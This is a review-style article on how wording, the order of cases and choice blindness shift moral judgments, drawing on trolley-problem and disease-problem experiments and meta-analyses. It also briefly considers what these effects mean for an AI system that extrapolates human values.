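# How Framing, Question Order and Choice Blindness Change Moral Judgments, and What This Means for Extrapolating Values

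## What does it mean for a moral judgment to be malleable?

Philosophers and psychologists often study moral judgment by asking people whether someone in a short imaginary case acts rightly. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander flips a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, there is no side track, and the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Suppose a reader judges the switch case first and finds it acceptable to flip the switch. If she had judged the footbridge case first, she might have called flipping the switch wrong, even though nothing in the switch case would have changed.

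A moral judgment is malleable if it changes with things that have no bearing on the case being judged, such as how the question is framed or the order in which questions are asked. This is a problem for anyone who treats moral judgments as evidence, because a judgment about the switch case in the trolley problem, for example, should depend only on the features of that case.

### The trolley cases and the Doctrine of Double Effect

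The philosopher Philippa Foot devised the original trolley problem, in which the trolley's driver makes the choice. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, made the chooser a bystander and added most of the variations that experimenters now use. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *How subtly do philosophers analyze*, presents four of them together under short names. In each, five people die if the agent does nothing, and one dies if the agent acts.

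| Case | What the agent does | Could the agent still save the five if the one person vanished beforehand? | Does the agent touch the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Diverts the trolley onto a dead-end side track, where it kills one person | Yes | No |
| Loop | Diverts the trolley onto a side track that rejoins the main line; one person's body stops it on the way | No | No |
| Drop | Opens a trapdoor, dropping a person from a footbridge into the trolley's path | No | No |
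| Push | Pushes that person off the footbridge by hand | No | Yes |

The third column shows Thomson's precise criterion for using somebody. In Switch, the one person is merely in the way and the rescue would work just as well without him, but in the other three cases the rescue requires his body.

Many philosophers have thought that this difference explains why Switch seems acceptable and Push does not. They appeal to the Doctrine of Double Effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that the doctrine excuses a harmful side effect only if the good at stake is large enough to outweigh the harm and, on some accounts, only if the agent also tries to keep the harm small. Traditional Catholic versions forbid harming as a means absolutely. Secular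 versions tend to be weaker, holding that a justification good enough for causing harm as a side effect may not be good enough for causing it as a means.

Drop and Loop separate factors that are combined in the comparison between Switch and Push. In Push, unlike in Switch, the agent both uses the victim and touches him. In Drop, the agent uses the victim without touching him, so anyone who condemns Push much more than Drop is responding to something that isn't part of the doctrine. Loop looks almost exactly like Switch, except that the rescue depends on the one person's body. Thomson thought that a bit of extra track could not make a major moral difference, and concluded that using a person could not be what separates the acceptable cases from the others. A defender of the doctrine can reply that Loop is worse than it looks. Thomson's own explanation was based on rights. The bystander in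 Switch redirects an existing threat towards fewer people, and turning a trolley does not in itself infringe anyone's rights, whereas shoving a man off a bridge does.

We can see what is odd about the reader in the opening example without settling this dispute. People can reasonably think that Switch and Push differ morally, or agree with some consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, that they don't. It is much harder to defend the view that the cases differ only for people who read Switch first.

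### Framing, order and choice blindness

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same case in different words. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, traces the term to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose best-known example concerns a deadly disease. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* uses a variant in which the disease threatens 800 people. Some participants read that Program A will save 200 people, while Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Others read that 600 people will die under A, while under B there is a one-in-four chance that nobody will die and a three-in-four chance that all 800 will. Both programs save 200 people on average under either description. If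 people prefer A under one description and B under the other, the wording has changed their judgment.

An order effect is a change in how a person judges a case, caused by the cases they judged before it. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, study it in trolley cases like those above. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* distinguishes two order effects. In the Switch effect, people find Switch less permissible after Push than when they judge it first. In the Loop effect, they find Loop less permissible after Push than after Switch. Because both groups in the Loop comparison judge another case before Loop, a difference between their ratings could mean that Push lowered them, that Switch raised them, or both.

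Many writers count order effects as framing effects. McDonald et al. (2021) define framing effects even more broadly, as any influence that comes from the judge's circumstances or the presentation rather than from the act being judged. By that definition, a bad smell in the room can produce a framing effect. A narrower definition that separates order effects from framing effects is useful in practice, because more careful wording can't prevent order effects, which can arise even when every word of a case stays the same.

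Choice blindness is the failure to notice that an answer presented as one's own is not the answer one gave. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment of this kind, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice with the picture in hand. On some trials the experimenter had used a card trick to give them the other face. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the method to moral opinions. Participants rated their agreement with moral statements, then explained some of their ratings after the researchers had secretly reversed the statements. A participant who defends the reversed position as the one she marked is confabulating, meaning that she sincerely gives reasons that cannot be the real reasons for her answer. Unlike wording and order,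 which affect the answer people give, choice blindness affects how much it proves when they later look at an answer and agree that it is theirs.

### Telling an irrelevant influence from a reason

Changing one's mind for a reason does not make a judgment malleable. Thomson, for example, argued in 1985 that the bystander may turn the trolley, and in 2008 that it would be wrong (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) compare moral judgments with food choices. Someone who orders pasta one day and pizza the next doesn't owe anyone an explanation, but someone who calls capital punishment immoral on Monday and fine on Tuesday does. Having heard a better argument or learned something about the case would be explanation enough.

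An influence on a moral judgment is irrelevant when it changes the judgment without changing the thing being judged, and the person would not count it as a reason. New facts don't meet the first condition because they change the case, as when Thomson imagines that the five people on the track are gangsters who tied the sixth man down themselves. A new argument leaves the case unchanged but doesn't meet the second condition, because a person who finds it convincing will cite it as a reason. Wording and order seem to meet both. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who ran their experiments on professional philosophers, similarly define a biasing factor as one that they assume philosophers would not endorse as legitimate on reflection.

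Both conditions can be hard to apply. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600, in which case the two descriptions do not present the same case. Order makes the second condition hard to apply too. The lecture notes *Framing Effects* start from the natural thought that how bad an act is cannot depend on when a bystander considers it, but then allow that one case may draw attention to part of the causal structure of another. A person who has just judged Push may notice for the first time that flipping the switch also kills somebody, and she may well call that a reason. Horne and Livengood (2017) add in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* that careful reasoning, memory and perception are all sensitive to order in some sense, and that few people would give up on them for that reason.

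That objection has merit, but it can be tested. If people learn something real about Switch from Push, then those who saw Switch first can learn it too once they have seen both cases. Researchers could let everyone revise their first answer at that point. If the two groups then agree, the earlier gap looks like the result of learning. If the gap remains, that explanation becomes much less plausible.

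### How experiments measure a shift

In a between-subjects design, different people see different versions. For example, 60 of 100 people might approve of an act under one wording, and 40 of another 100 under a second. If the researcher assigned people to the groups at random, the 20-point gap is an estimate of the wording's effect. In a within-subjects design, the same people see every version. The researcher might ask 100 people the question in both wordings and find that 30 of them answer differently under the two wordings.

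Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that between-subjects designs alone cannot show how far framing effects extend, and simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve under one framing, and 40 of 100 different people approve under another. This could mean that 20 in every hundred people would change their answer if the framing changed. It could equally mean that all hundred would, with 60 switching from approval to disapproval and 40 switching the other way. The difference between the groups gives only the minimum number of people who would change their answer.

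Within-subjects designs also have problems. People may notice the repetition and answer the same way just to be consistent. Others would answer differently the second time even if nothing had changed, so researchers need to know how often that happens. It is also hard to measure order effects on a single case this way, because a person can judge Switch for the first time only once. Researchers therefore usually compare people who judged Switch first with people who judged it after something else.

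Two numbers express the size of a shift. The first, Cohen's d, suits ratings on a scale. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If one group rates an act's badness at 4.5 on average and another at 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in both, d is 0.5. The groups would still overlap a great deal, since with bell-shaped ratings only about 69 percent of the harsher group would fall above the milder group's average.

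The odds ratio suits yes-or-no answers. The odds of approval are the share who approve divided by the share who do not, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. If 60 percent approve in one group and 40 percent in the other, the odds are 1.5 and about 0.67, and the odds ratio is 2.25. A value of 1 means no difference, and swapping the groups turns 2.25 into its reciprocal, about 0.44. In this example, the share who approve is 1.5 times as large in the first group as in the second, even though the odds ratio is 2.25.

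### Reflective equilibrium and extrapolation

Careful reflection might remove these shifts if they affect only first impressions. The standard account of such reflection in ethics is reflective equilibrium, which the political philosopher John Rawls made famous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person begins with considered judgments, those she makes when she is calm and reasonably well informed and has nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for general principles that would account for these judgments, and where a principle and a judgment clash, she revises one or the other until they fit together. In the narrow version, she only makes the views she started with more coherent. In the wide version, she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about people and society, and she may have to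 give up any of her starting views.

Rawls's entry conditions do not screen out order effects. The reader in the opening example can be well informed, calm and disinterested, and her verdict on Switch can still depend on what came before it. Coherence doesn't obviously help either. Suppose one person starts with Switch, judges it acceptable and Push wrong, and adopts the Doctrine of Double Effect to explain the difference. Another starts with Push, condemns both acts, and adopts a principle against killing anyone to save others. Each person's judgments agree with her principles, and neither feels a need to revise them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong raise a related worry about a single person over time. Someone who gives incompatible verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances cannot reach equilibrium until she drops one of them, and if she has no independent way to tell which is correct,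 she has no good ground for choosing. Wide reflection would give both people more to consider, including Loop, Drop and the arguments about rights, but somebody still has to decide the order. The encyclopedia mentions a "directed" form of the method that prescribes a sequence of cases.

An extrapolating system would predict what people would conclude under idealized reflection and treat that prediction as their values. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this as the aim for a superintelligent AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his introductory example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this may say that Fred really wants box B, since he would ask for it if he knew. The full proposal also covers moral growth, including what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they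 wished to be. Any honest way of telling Fred where the diamond is would lead him to choose box B, but his verdict on Switch may depend on how the system guides his reflection. A simulated Fred who considers Push first could settle on a different verdict from one who begins with Switch, and the system has to choose an order. *Normative extrapolated volition*, a reference article on the underlying moral theory, calls for the process to separate valid arguments from "arguments that merely change our minds", but a sequence of cases is neither kind of argument. If Fred's judgments depend on presentation, part of what the system reports as his values comes from its own choices. The system's leverage is the range of conclusions it could reach by varying those choices.

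## How much does wording change moral judgments?

Wording is the easiest part of a case's presentation to study because a researcher can change one sentence and keep the rest the same. Psychologists have run well over a hundred such experiments, most of them based on the same problem about an epidemic. They leave little doubt that wording changes what people choose when lives are at stake. It is less clear how large the effect is, or whether wording also changes people's beliefs about right and wrong.

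### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. All of them read that the US was preparing for an unusual disease that experts expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between two programs to fight it, A and B. A second group of 155 chose between programs C and D.

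| Program | Description | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| B | 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 probability that no people will be saved | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 22% |
| D | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 probability that 600 people will die | 78% |

This is the original version of the 800-person problem described earlier. If the numbers are exact, A is the same program as C, because saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, and B is the same gamble as D. A student who prefers the certain outcome in one pair should therefore prefer it in the other. But 72 percent chose the certain outcome when the questionnaire mentioned people saved, and only 22 percent chose it when the questionnaire mentioned deaths. The 50-point gap between the two groups implies that at least half of the students would have answered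 differently under the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, and, according to *Framing Effects*, later researchers found it among professional philosophers.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. In the older theory of expected utility, a person weights the value of each final outcome by its probability, so rewording the outcomes makes no difference. In prospect theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and the wording can move that point. A reader of "200 people will be saved" tends to start from 600 deaths and count the survivors as gains, while a reader of "400 people will die" tends to start from no deaths and count the victims as losses.

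Second, each additional gain or loss has less impact than the one before. The first hundred lives saved make more of an impression than the sixth hundred, and the same is true of deaths. Square roots can illustrate this pattern, although Tversky and Kahneman do not commit to that formula. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2, so the certain option is preferred. Among losses, 400 certain deaths count as −20, while a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths counts as two-thirds of −24.5, or about −16.3, so the gamble is preferred.

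Prospect theory also holds that people give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they should. This has the same effect, because it makes a chance of saving everyone less attractive and a chance of losing everyone less frightening. The theory's best-known claim, that losses weigh more than equal gains, doesn't change the prediction here. Doubling the impact of every loss would turn −20 and −16.3 into −40 and −32.6, and the gamble would still have the higher value.

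None of this justifies the answers. The six-hundredth victim of an epidemic has as much to lose as the first, and it would be strange to think that how much one death matters compared with the other depends on whether a questionnaire is worded in terms of lives saved or lives lost.

### Saving five or killing one

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, tested how wording affects judgments about dilemmas in which one group of people or another must die. Half of their participants read the problems in a Kill wording and half in a Save wording, with identical outcomes. Demaree-Cotton reports that in one of the problems, Switch, people were more likely to agree with diverting the trolley when the wording mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the one, even though everybody knew that five would live and one would die.

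Both options in Switch have certain outcomes, so attitudes to risk cannot explain this shift. Perhaps the wording draws attention to one half of what the agent does. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* gives a more recent case that isolates this possibility well. A shark is swimming toward five swimmers, and Carl, on a pier, can lure it away with loud noises, but a fisherman is in its path. The story tells every participant that the noise would save the five and kill the fisherman. Only the question afterward differs, mentioning the people saved in one version and the people killed in the other. A shift therefore cannot be explained by one group having missed half of the facts.

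### The average effect, before and after correction

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled published experiments that described the same options by either their good or their bad outcomes. They kept 109 of 3,613 articles, covering 146 experiments and 49,564 participants. The average effect was d = 0.50 (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57) in between-subjects designs and d = 0.67 in the much smaller set of within-subjects designs. The higher within-subjects figure does not show a larger effect, because it divides the average difference by the spread of people's individual changes instead of the spread of their answers.

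The average effect was similar for students (0.52) and other participants (0.46), and almost identical online and in person. It was 0.51 for scenarios that put human lives at risk and 0.43 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

These averages come from published work, and journals are more likely to publish striking results. McDonald and colleagues checked for this bias by plotting each result against its precision. Small experiments are imprecise, so by chance some should overestimate an effect and others should underestimate it by about as much, scattering them evenly around the average. But small experiments with weak effects were largely missing, and suspiciously many results fell right at the conventional threshold of statistical significance.

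McDonald and colleagues corrected for the gap with a method called trim and fill. It removes the most extreme results on the crowded side of the plot until the rest look symmetrical, and recalculates the center from those. It then puts the extreme results back, adds an invented mirror image of each on the empty side, and takes the average again. This added 93 invented results to the 243 real ones, and the average fell from 0.50 to 0.22, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.28.

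If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, a d of 0.50 means that about 61 percent choose an option under one wording and 39 percent choose it under the other. A d of 0.22 means about 55 and 45 percent. The 72 and 22 percent among the students in 1981 convert to a d of about 1.2 by the same method, so the most famous result in this literature is much larger than the typical one.

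The corrected figure is also uncertain. Trim and fill assumes that the plot is lopsided because weak results went unpublished, but small experiments could also find larger effects for other reasons, such as using more gripping scenarios. The results also varied between experiments much more than chance would explain, so the average, corrected or not, combines cases in which wording matters a lot with cases in which it hardly matters.

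### Is choosing a program a moral judgment?

Of the 243 results in the meta-analysis, 116 come from the disease problem in its original form. Another 91 come from versions that change the number of lives or replace the disease with another catastrophe. Only 36 come from anything else, including the trolley cases.

Participants in the disease problem answer the question "Which of the two programs would you favor?" and are never asked whether either program is wrong. McDonald and colleagues' rules exclude experiments in which participants give a choice or preference instead of a moral judgment, so it is not obvious why the disease problem qualifies. Demaree-Cotton, who reviewed the same field earlier, left out both Tversky and Kahneman's experiment and Petrinovich and O'Neill's for this reason. Questions about what to choose, or what someone should do, may bring in practical considerations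 as well as moral ones, and Demaree-Cotton suspects that they also produce larger effects.

The disease problem arguably counts as a test of moral judgment, since the choice determines who lives, and McDonald and colleagues treat medical decisions made on someone else's behalf as moral judgments. A health minister who picked Program A would expect to defend it in moral terms. But a student who favors A may think B is just as acceptable, and she could then pick A under one wording and D under the other without changing any of her moral beliefs. To find out whether her beliefs had changed, a researcher would have to ask whether it would be wrong to pick the other program.

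McDonald and colleagues report an average effect of 0.53 for modified versions of the disease problem and 0.46 for everything except the original. These averages imply an effect of around 0.3 for the remaining 36 results, before any correction for publication bias. This estimate is rough because it ignores the greater weight given to more precise studies, but it suggests that the effect shrinks as the cases get further from the disease problem. There is strong evidence that wording changes life-and-death choices, but much weaker evidence that it changes judgments of right and wrong. The later section on reliability covers how much error either change would imply.

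### Changing the question instead of the case

Researchers can also keep the case fixed and reword the question. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O’Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) showed 740 people in the United States 15 short stories, including trolley cases and stories about lies, incest and cannibalism. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how much they agreed with a statement condemning the act in each story. Every statement a participant saw used the same word, which was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Half of the participants saw "morally" before that word.

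The choice of word made little difference. Average ratings across all the stories ranged from 5.45 for "blameworthy" to 5.81 for "wrong". O'Hara and colleagues found no wording effect for the stories about deceit, those about luck, or those that contrasted harm with mere offense. The clearest differences were for disgusting acts, which people condemned less when the question included "morally" (an average of 3.37 instead of 4.09). Both averages were still on the same side of the scale's midpoint, so the wording affected how strongly people answered more than which answer they gave. In the trolley cases, the order of the stories shifted ratings by more than a point, a larger effect than any word had in any group of stories.

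These small differences are also the easiest for people to defend. "Wrong" and "blameworthy" do not mean the same thing, since someone can do wrong and have a good excuse. However, each participant rated many very different acts with the same word, which O'Hara and colleagues acknowledge may have hidden some effects.

Changing the task has larger effects. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) compared killing one person directly to save many others with killing one person indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, to save only a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they evaluated the acts separately, but judged the indirect killing to be worse when they evaluated both together. This reversal appeared both when different people did the two tasks and when the same people did both, across six studies with 719 participants in total.

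A plausible explanation is that the number of people saved is hard to assess alone. Killing someone directly seems bad without any comparison, whereas saving "many" looks impressive mainly beside saving "a few". If so, joint evaluation gives people a reason they lacked before, and the reversal might be a case of learning. This explanation does not apply to another of the team's findings. In a matching task, people typically supply a number that would make two options equally good, and the researcher infers their ranking from it. Matching favored direct killing to save many more often than a simple choice between the two acts did. Both tasks presented the acts side by side, so both groups could compare them. Landy and colleagues conclude that people sometimes construct a moral judgment on the spot to suit the task.

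### Do the two descriptions mean the same thing?

Everything so far assumes that the two wordings of the disease problem describe the same programs. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, denies this because of the "at least" reading mentioned earlier. If both numbers are minimums, A is better than C, because A might save more than 200 people and C might save fewer. It would then make sense to choose the certain option in the first pair and the gamble in the second.

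Mandel tested the idea with a similar problem about 600 people in a war zone. After participants chose a program, Mandel asked how they had understood the number. Sixty-four percent had read it as "at least", 30 percent as "exactly" and 6 percent as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read it as "at least". Mandel then completed the descriptions to say that the first program would save 200 people and not save 400. The share of "at least" readings dropped to 24 percent, and the framing effect disappeared.

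When participants learned that only 200 doses of vaccine existed, most took "200 saved" to mean at most 200 and "400 will die" to mean at least 400. These readings are equivalent, and an earlier experiment that gave the same explanation found no framing effect.

Participants reported their readings after choosing, so some may have settled on a reading that made sense of their choice. A better test is to remove the ambiguity in advance and see whether the effect goes away, which Mandel also did by adding the word "exactly". Without "exactly", 58 percent chose the certain option under one wording and 26 percent under the other. With the word added, the figures were 59 and 43 percent. There were about 38 people per group, so the smaller gap could easily be due to chance.

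Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with the word "exactly" added and about 98 people per group, and still found a strong framing effect. They also report that their colleague Uri Simonsohn uses "exactly" when he runs the problem in class every year. In two recent years, with 250 students, 63 percent chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25 percent when it was described as letting 400 die. Mandel welcomed the replication and published a longer response. Even so, if the effect survives a word that rules out the "at least" reading, that reading cannot be the whole explanation.

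The newest evidence on completed descriptions comes from DeKay (2026), *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*. DeKay points out that the standard problem describes both sides of the gamble but only one side of the certain option. He gave 1,697 US adults four scenarios each, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, and varied which sides the descriptions mentioned. The table shows some of the combinations using the numbers from the original disease problem, but the percentages cover all four scenarios.

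| Certain option | Gamble | Share who chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 200 saved | 2/3 chance none saved | 11.3% |
| 200 saved | 1/3 chance 600 saved, 2/3 chance none saved (standard) | 23.8% |
| 200 saved, 400 not saved | 1/3 chance 600 saved, 2/3 chance none saved (complete) | 25.0% |
| 400 not saved | 1/3 chance 600 saved | 62.0% |
| 200 do not die | 2/3 chance 600 die | 20.7% |
| 200 do not die, 400 die | 1/3 chance none die, 2/3 chance 600 die (complete) | 34.9% |
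| 400 die | 1/3 chance none die, 2/3 chance 600 die (standard) | 47.5% |
| 400 die | 1/3 chance none die | 82.3% |

The two frames differ by about 24 points with the standard wording and by about 10 with complete descriptions. So more than half of the usual effect comes from what the descriptions leave out, but a real effect of wording remains when they leave out nothing. Most earlier experiments with complete descriptions had fewer than 100 participants and could easily have missed this effect, while DeKay's had 477. Because 200 and 400 account for all 600 people, reading either number as a minimum doesn't change the outcome. The remaining effect therefore can't be justified by the quarter of readers who still took the number as a minimum in the complete version, as a defender of Mandel might argue.

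The 24-point gap with the standard wording corresponds to a d of about 0.6, which is close to the meta-analysis's uncorrected average for the disease problem and well above its corrected estimate of 0.22. Trim and fill may therefore have overcorrected for this type of problem, although only 118 of DeKay's participants saw that wording.

In the extreme rows of the table, DeKay moved the share who gambled from 11 percent to 82 percent by choosing which true statements to include. The words "saved" and "die" were not the main influence, since 62 percent gambled in one version about saving and only 21 percent in one about dying. These one-sided descriptions are not equivalent to each other, so the differences are not framing effects in the strict sense, but they show how far an author can steer people without writing anything false.

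Prospect theory has trouble explaining the results in the table because it does not specify what people infer about the half of an outcome that a description omits. DeKay gets better predictions from a simple score. A description gets +1 if it mentions only the good side, −1 if it mentions only the bad side and 0 if it mentions both. The model predicts that people lean toward the option with the higher score. The score alone predicts no difference between the complete descriptions. To explain the remaining 10-point difference, DeKay assumes that people find "400 people will not be saved" milder than "no people will be saved". The revised model also fit data from an earlier experiment, but DeKay had not preregistered the model, so it needs a new test.

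*Harms, Benefits, and Framing Effects*, a 2017 post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, summarizes an argument by the philosophers Dreisbach and Guevara that "400 will die" also hints at a different cause of death. A reader might, for example, picture the program itself killing people. Someone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save could then give different answers to the two versions without being inconsistent.

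### What a choice of words reveals

A listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, give the example of a cup filled to the halfway line. People tend to call it half empty if it used to be full and half full if it used to be empty, so a listener can infer something about the cup's past. Speakers also reveal their attitudes this way. In an earlier experiment by Sher and McKenzie, participants describing a research team's record were more likely to describe it in terms of its successes if they had read that the team was strong. Someone who hears that a treatment has an 85 percent survival rate, rather than a 15 percent death rate, can therefore reasonably suspect that the speaker thinks well of it.

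This argument works best when the wording describes a single thing. It could apply to the Kill and Save wordings, since a speaker who calls diverting the trolley "killing one" sounds disapproving. But participants who change their answers for that reason are deferring to what the questionnaire's author seems to think, which is a poor basis for a verdict on Switch. The argument is weaker for the disease problem, where both programs appear in the same frame, so the wording would have to suggest that one is better than the other. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has shown how it could.

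Their other argument avoids this difficulty. Requiring people to choose the same program under both descriptions assumes that they have a definite ranking of the programs, and often they may not. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact figure in mind. In the same way, she may have no settled view about whether saving some people for certain is better than a gamble that saves as many on average. If neither program is better by her own values, she makes no mistake in choosing one under one wording and the other under another.

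Many participants seem to think it is reasonable to answer the two versions differently. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984 that people who notice their conflicting answers want to be consistent, but they reported no data on this. McKenzie and colleagues gave participants both versions of a slightly modified disease problem. Of those who passed a comprehension check, 71 percent chose the certain option in the "saved" version and 55 percent in the "die" version. Participants then saw the versions side by side and rated how reasonable it was to answer them differently, from −3 to 3. The average was 0.4, and among those who had shown a framing effect it was 1.3. Arguments for and against consistency barely changed these ratings. In a 1993 study by Frisch, between 47 and 69 percent of the people whose answers had shifted said that the two versions deserved the same treatment, so at least a large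 minority saw nothing wrong with their answers.

Kahneman later took a partly similar view. *Framing Effects* quotes him as writing that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". He and McKenzie's team agree that there may be no hidden preference for the wording to distort, but they disagree about whether that is a defect. McKenzie's team has a good case that it isn't one in the disease problem, because the programs are equally good on average and a person can accept either. The defense does not extend so easily to Switch, because someone who calls diverting the trolley wrong under one wording and permissible under the other has made two contradictory judgments, at least one of which is false.

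## When does the order of cases change moral judgments?

In 1996 the psychologists Haidt and Baron asked people how wrong it was to lie while selling a car. Nick, the seller in their story, owns a 1984 Mazda with 40,000 miles on it, as Demaree-Cotton recounts. He knows that a third of the cars made that year break down at 50,000 miles because of a manufacturing defect. When a buyer, Kathy, asks which year had the defect, he tells her it was 1983, and she pays $4,700 for the car.

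Participants read three versions, in which Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend, and rated Nick's behavior after each one. Half of them started with the stranger and half with the friend. Of those who started with the stranger, 88 percent rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger. Of those who started with the friend, only 66 percent did, and more of them than in the other group gave the two lies the same rating.

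Perhaps the people who started with the friend condemned Nick so firmly that they saw no reason to judge him less harshly when the victim was a stranger. The percentages can't confirm this, because they show only how each person's two ratings compared, not which rating the order changed. Trolley experiments are more informative because the researchers reported results for each case separately.

### Push changes Switch, but Switch barely changes Push

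Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008), in *An experimental investigation of emotions and reasoning in the trolley problem*, asked people to judge Switch and Push, varying which came first. When Switch came first, 94 percent found it acceptable to divert the trolley, compared with 78 percent when it followed Push. The order made almost no difference to Push, which 46 percent found acceptable when it came first and 48 percent when it followed Switch.

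Wiegmann and colleagues, who report those percentages, found the same pattern when they reanalyzed Petrinovich and O'Neill's data from 1996. On a scale from −5 to +5, agreement with diverting the trolley averaged 2.9 when Switch came first and 1.5 when it followed two medical cases in which saving five patients means killing a healthy person. Ratings of the medical cases hardly changed.

Wiegmann and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 50 people at the University of Göttingen. In the scenario, a train is about to kill three workers, and an employee can save them by causing the death of one stranger. Participants judged five versions, rating from 1 to 6 whether the employee should act. Half went from Switch to Push, and half went from Push to Switch. The three cases in between were chosen so that each case differed only slightly from the next. A separate group of 100 students judged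 one case each, which shows how people rate the cases without influence from earlier ones.

| Case | Judged alone | Switch first, Push last | Push first, Switch last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

People who started with Switch gave about the same ratings as people who saw a single case. Those who started with Push rated every later case more harshly. Their average rating for Switch fell below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so they leaned against an act that the other groups favored.

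In the individual answers, disapproval carried over to the milder cases more than approval carried over to the harsher ones. Twenty of the 25 people who started with Push said that Karl should not push, and only three of those 20 approved of acting in any later case. Of the 17 people who started with Switch and approved of it, 11 had changed to disapproval by the time they reached Push.

The difference for Switch has a d of about 0.95, but with only 25 people per order, the true value could plausibly be from 0.4 to 1.5. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, repeated the comparison online with 162 people who judged only Switch and Push. Switch was again less acceptable after Push, with a d of 0.60, and they detected no change in Push. The smaller effect fits Wiegmann and colleagues' suspicion that gradual steps make it harder to see where the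 cases differ. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, including the participants and the number of cases.

Liao and colleagues (2012) found that order also affects judgments about Loop, the case in which the side track rejoins the main line and the trolley stops only because it hits someone. According to *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, more people thought it permissible to divert the trolley in Loop after judging Switch than after judging Push. Thomson's argument against the Doctrine of Double Effect depends on Loop seeming acceptable, so readers are more likely to accept the argument if they consider Switch first than if they consider Push first. Philosophers usually present Loop after Switch, because it is a variation on Switch, and this order favors Thomson's argument.

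### Why does the harsher case have more influence?

The simplest explanation is that people want to be consistent, but this accounts for only some of the influence we would expect. Someone who has just said that Karl must not push a man to his death will say the same about another case in which he can kill one person to save several, unless she can think of a reason to answer differently. People who have approved of flipping the switch should likewise feel some pressure to approve of pushing, but the results for Push show very little of it.

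Wiegmann and colleagues suggest an addition that would explain the asymmetry. People usually feel that a prohibition needs a justification and a permission doesn't. A participant who condemns Push may therefore think of a principle that also prohibits flipping the switch, such as "you must not kill an innocent person". A participant who approves of Switch doesn't need a principle, and so has none to apply to Push. If this is right, the effect should be strongest among people who thought of a principle while judging Push, and weaker if that principle was a narrower one, such as a rule against pushing people.

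Some evidence suggests that people's desire for consistency is limited. Lanteri and colleagues also asked participants for general moral opinions on the themes of the trolley problem, and about half gave opinions that conflicted with their earlier verdicts.

Lanteri and colleagues explain the asymmetry by emotion. Brain-imaging studies by Joshua Greene and others found that cases like Push activate regions associated with emotion more than cases like Switch do. On their account, Push produces an immediate aversion that reasoning does little to change, so its rating stays the same wherever it appears. The aversion lingers and makes Switch seem worse when it comes second. Switch produces no comparable feeling, so it doesn't affect how people judge Push. If they are right, an upsetting first case should influence judgments of later cases whatever their structure, and the effect should disappear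 when the first case is not upsetting.

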